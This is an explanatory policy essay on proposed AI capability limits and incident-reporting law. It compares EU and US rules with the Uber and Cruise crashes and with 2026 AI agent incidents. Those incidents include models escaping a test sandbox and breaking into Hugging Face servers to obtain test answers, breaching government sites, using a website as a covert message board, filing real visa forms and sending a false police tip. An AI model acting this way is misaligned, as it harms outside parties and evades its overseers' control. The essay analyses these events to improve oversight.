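In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that AI companies adopt common limits. Jakub Pachocki made the proposal first, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, set out the wider case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it has adequate safeguards.

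A shared limit would remove one reason to loosen a threshold, the fear that a competitor will not wait. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

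The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability *p* it assigned to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Then

loss = −(average of ln *p*), and perplexity = e^loss

If the probabilities for four successive words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

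Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. A limit based on loss could therefore apply before a company has finished building a dangerous model, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a working model.

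Kaplan's main objection is that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with a perplexity of 4 could differ enormously in what they can do. Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game and would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning. The resulting model would comply with the limit but might be more dangerous.

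These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but it could still be one of several, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. A company could be required to stop when any of them reached its limit, much as a team's ML Test Score depends on its weakest section. That would make it harder to gain from shifting effort between stages of training, though somebody would still have to choose the limits. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it has not said at what perplexity it expects monitoring to become a problem.

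Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a speed limit, one of the legislative principles discussed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A waiting period is easy to check and hard to game, and it gives staff time to notice and report problems. But it will end on schedule even if nobody has looked for problems, so it needs a condition like Utah's, with a test the model must pass before the company can use it.

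## Reporting rules tested by investigated incidents

For years, AI companies decided which failures to report to regulators. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Several US states have since passed reporting laws. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other companies' systems and sent false information to government offices. Most of these incidents either fell outside the new laws or were not clearly covered by them.

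### The rules and their dates

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (delayed in practice) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | National market regulator | Not covered | Company must investigate and correct |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Not covered | Company must document the incident and possible remedies |
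| California's SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office; a public safety authority for 24-hour notices | Mostly not covered | No independent investigation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | New state office | Mostly not covered | No independent investigation |
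| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incident | No legal deadline | The three agencies | Covered | Company should find the root cause |

The EU's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
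- serious harm to property or the environment.

An AI system can cause a reportable incident indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a mistaken medical analysis that harms a patient only after a doctor acts on it. A company that fails to report can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

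Article 73 also protects evidence. A company must investigate without delay, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The rule is useful for learned models because investigators need the exact version that failed.

The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed its rules for those. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the amendments received their last approval in June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and August 2028 for the rest. Article 73 will therefore have little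 practical effect before those dates.

The start date of the reporting duty for general-purpose models did not change. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August. The duty requires reports "without undue delay", which is vague, but a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets firmer deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code is voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

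The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list the laws that could still apply. For example, public companies must disclose within four business days any cybersecurity incident that matters to investors, and every state requires notice of some data breaches. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell anyone.

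California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death or an injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

### The federal practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) takes a much broader approach. It uses the US administration's term "super intelligence" for highly capable AI. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an attacker planted the instruction, the event is classed under cybersecurity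 instead.

The ten practices range from limiting an agent's access before a test to notifying the government afterwards, so a company could use them as a checklist. Several are easy to confirm, such as whether the agent can reach only approved parts of the network. Others need judgement, because the agencies have left a severity scale for future work and companies must decide which actions are "significant". The NSA's announcement adds to the uncertainty by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that read only the announcement might leave out an escape that stayed inside its own network.

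The agencies are still developing this guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers and users among the subjects for further work.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, published its findings 20 months later.

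The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so it began to slow only 0.2 seconds before hitting her. The operator had been looking at a phone.

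The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also examined how Uber ran its tests. The company had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and it had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo, the manufacturer, had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

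Retraining the software to recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks would have fixed only one of the faults. A second operator or Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have saved Herzberg without any change to the learned model. Uber later restored both safeguards and removed the one-second delay.

According to *The Information*, an Uber manager had also warned executives by email five days before the crash that a test car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. The email shows that a report can reach the right people without leading to changes in time, though it does not prove that acting on it would have prevented the death.

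After the crash, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. An engineer trying to prevent another crash would learn far more from the NTSB's account than from the criminal case.

### The Cruise crash and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that she was under the car. The car moved off to pull over, which is sensible after many minor collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

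Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but their statements to journalists described the first impact and left out what followed. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show officials the full video and expected them to see from it what had happened. A poor internet connection interrupted some showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The firm did not establish that staff meant to deceive regulators, but it criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude.

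Cruise's first written reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order omitted the dragging too. The omission had consequences separate from those of the crash:

| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, citing both safety and misrepresentation |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 settlement |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting for at least two years |
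| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, with Cruise admitting that it had filed a false report |

The penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars and changed how they respond to such collisions. Addressing the technical fault therefore took about a month, but Cruise never resumed its driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

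The Cruise case is strong evidence for requiring raw data as well as a written account, because the video showed the dragging, which Cruise could omit from its reports. The case also shows the value of a second source, since the Department of Motor Vehicles said it had first learned of the dragging from another agency.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), two models escaped the restricted test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July. It later published a technical report and allowed the evaluator METR to investigate.

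*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts that OpenAI notified the EU of the event, but officials in California, where the company is based, said it did not meet the state's threshold. The officials' reading is unsurprising, since nobody had died or been injured.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the break-in caused none of the harms in the EU's definition of a serious incident, at least on a narrow reading. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test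 over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, likewise reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the EU AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures to it insufficient. The office asked for more information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A regulator that can request more information can correct an incomplete report, but only if it knows that there was an incident.

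Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The company had sent the AI Office no formal report about the incident. It also had not reported an earlier case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret its reporting duty narrowly.

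OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia that an agent had breached a government website containing Medicare statistics. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Article 73 addresses this problem by allowing companies to file an incomplete report first and a full one later.

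### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several more unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October.

In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. In another case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

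The dates show where the delays arose:

| Event in 2026 | Happened | Company knew | Authorities told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | By mid-September | No formal report to the EU | September, by outsiders |
| Anthropic's visa forms | May and August | By October | US government | October |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | EU AI Office | 21 July |
| Anthropic's police tip | July | Late September | Police, early October | October |

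In the police case, police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detection and reporting. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. Once staff found it, they told the police within about two weeks. A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because most deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet its deadlines even if the people affected aren't told for months.

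No reporting statute clearly covered either case. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the US states' definition, and neither the forms nor the tip obviously caused a harm on the EU's list. New York's law had not taken effect. Both events fit the federal definition of a control incident, but the agencies published that definition only after Anthropic's disclosure. A few days earlier, the White House's task force on advanced AI had demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, but according to Hoefer, officials still had to design the reporting process.

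A reporting threshold based on actual harm excludes near misses such as the police tip. Officers who believed it could have wasted time or confronted an innocent person. An aviation analyst would want to know about such a near miss, but Anthropic apparently had no statutory duty to report it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its recommendations in September, before Anthropic's October disclosures. They address weaknesses that appear in both companies' cases:

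| Recommendation | Relevant case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A false police tip can cause no known harm and still reveal a dangerous fault |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Hugging Face and the visa forms both involved tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI agreed |
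| Make it easier to tell which agent did something | OpenAI and outside researchers gave different accounts of what happened at RubyGems |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found the police tip about two months after it was sent |
| Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI delayed telling Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Several developers had similar failures in testing |

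The recommendation on preserving data seems the easiest to defend. Logs of internal tests raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' conversations, so developers have less reason to delete them early.

Requiring developers to report near misses could produce an unmanageable number of reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month. If one task in 10,000 leads to a near miss, the developer would file 1,000 reports a month, far fewer than the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles. If the rate is one in 100, it would file 100,000. The definition of a near miss and the tools for grouping similar events would therefore matter as much as the duty to report. A sensible compromise is to require individual reports of the worst near misses and monthly counts of the rest, along with the total number of tasks.

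GovAI's proposals would still leave some agents out if lawmakers applied them only to frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises New York's law for relying on the computing power used to train a model. Matias and Zhang would consider how freely an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it. They also argue that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, often cannot see what happens after release, so the companies that deploy those models would have to report too.

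### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group formed by Nvidia and other companies, published plans for a voluntary reporting channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

Under the draft, a company would report an incident or near miss in confidence. The exchange would notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice based on its findings. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the output could include reusable tests and standard settings. These would make the output more useful to engineers than a public database compiled from news stories. A developer could run a test based on a competitor's failure without knowing which competitor had failed.

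Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news.

Like aviation's reporting system, the exchange emphasizes learning and confidentiality, but it cannot waive a government's penalties or stop a customer from suing. When SiliconANGLE reported on the proposal, the alliance had more than 120 members, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A similar gap limited the confidential reporting system on American railroads, which for years included none of the largest freight companies. The draft would prevent any single company from controlling the findings, which might help persuade competitors to join.

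Outside researchers also need a safe way to report. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. They propose a standard report form, legal wording that protects good-faith research, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. The RubyGems case supports the idea, since outsiders revealed it when OpenAI's own reporting had not.

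### Protection for candid reporters

McGregor points out that a candid account can help someone sue the company that reports, which is the best argument for protecting such companies. Hoefer lists what the account may contain: what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Lawyers will advise engineers to leave out these facts, even though other companies need these facts most.

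Opponents reply that immunity would protect the party best able to prevent the harm. The person harmed by an AI system usually cannot see its logs, so a secret report may be the only good evidence of what happened. Liability also gives companies a reason to take care before an incident, and data-breach laws reduced identity theft without promising leniency. Aviation's system is weak support for corporate immunity, because it mainly protects individual pilots and does not cover accidents.

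Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million in claims and lost business. Hiding it would cost $10 million if it came out, but the company thinks the chance of that is 10%. The expected cost of hiding it is $1 million, so hiding it is cheaper than reporting it. Reporting becomes cheaper if the chance of discovery rises above 20%, or if legal protection reduces the cost of reporting to less than $1 million. Independent detection can therefore partly replace a safe harbour without taking anything away from victims.

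Whether incident reports should be public is also disputed. Companies can reasonably object to publishing details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law partly for such reasons. But if only regulators see the reports, nobody else can check whether the regulators acted on them. Independent researchers also need enough detail to notice when failures at two companies have the same cause.

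The law on NTSB investigations offers a workable compromise. Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would protect a company's analysis of its mistakes while keeping its logs available to victims. Regulators could also waive fines for promptly reported near misses, as the FAA does for pilots. The waiver should not cover concealment, deliberate violations or incidents that seriously hurt someone. It would not have protected Cruise, but it might have protected a company in Anthropic's position after the visa forms.

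Employees need separate protection, because an engineer may want to report an incident that the company prefers to hide, and a safe harbour for companies would not protect the engineer. The AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers.

### Causes without rates

Investigators can learn a lot from a single incident. The NTSB reconstructed Uber's crash almost to the tenth of a second, and Volvo used simulations to show what would probably have prevented it. One incident is also enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could no longer claim that its test environment kept its models from getting out.

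Comparing cases can reveal a shared weakness. In the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's July incidents and the visa applications, models that were meant to work in a test environment reached real systems. Each investigation may find a different reason for the model's behavior, but all three cases support the same checklist item, confirming before a test that the model cannot reach live systems. A check of the network settings might still miss a flaw that a capable model can exploit.

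Investigating incidents does not establish a failure rate, even when the exposure is known. Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by the time of Herzberg's death. One death in that distance is equivalent to 33 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the rate of 1.09 for American drivers. But with a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 186, which includes the rate for American drivers. The investigation gave good reasons to think Uber's testing was dangerous, but one death is not enough to show that its cars were more dangerous than ordinary drivers.

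For the agent incidents, outsiders don't even have an equivalent of the miles. The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The disclosures from July to October may therefore reflect better searching, more testing, more capable models or all three. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only if developers published how many tasks their agents carried out under test, what share of the logs was reviewed, and how many control incidents and near misses the reviewers found.
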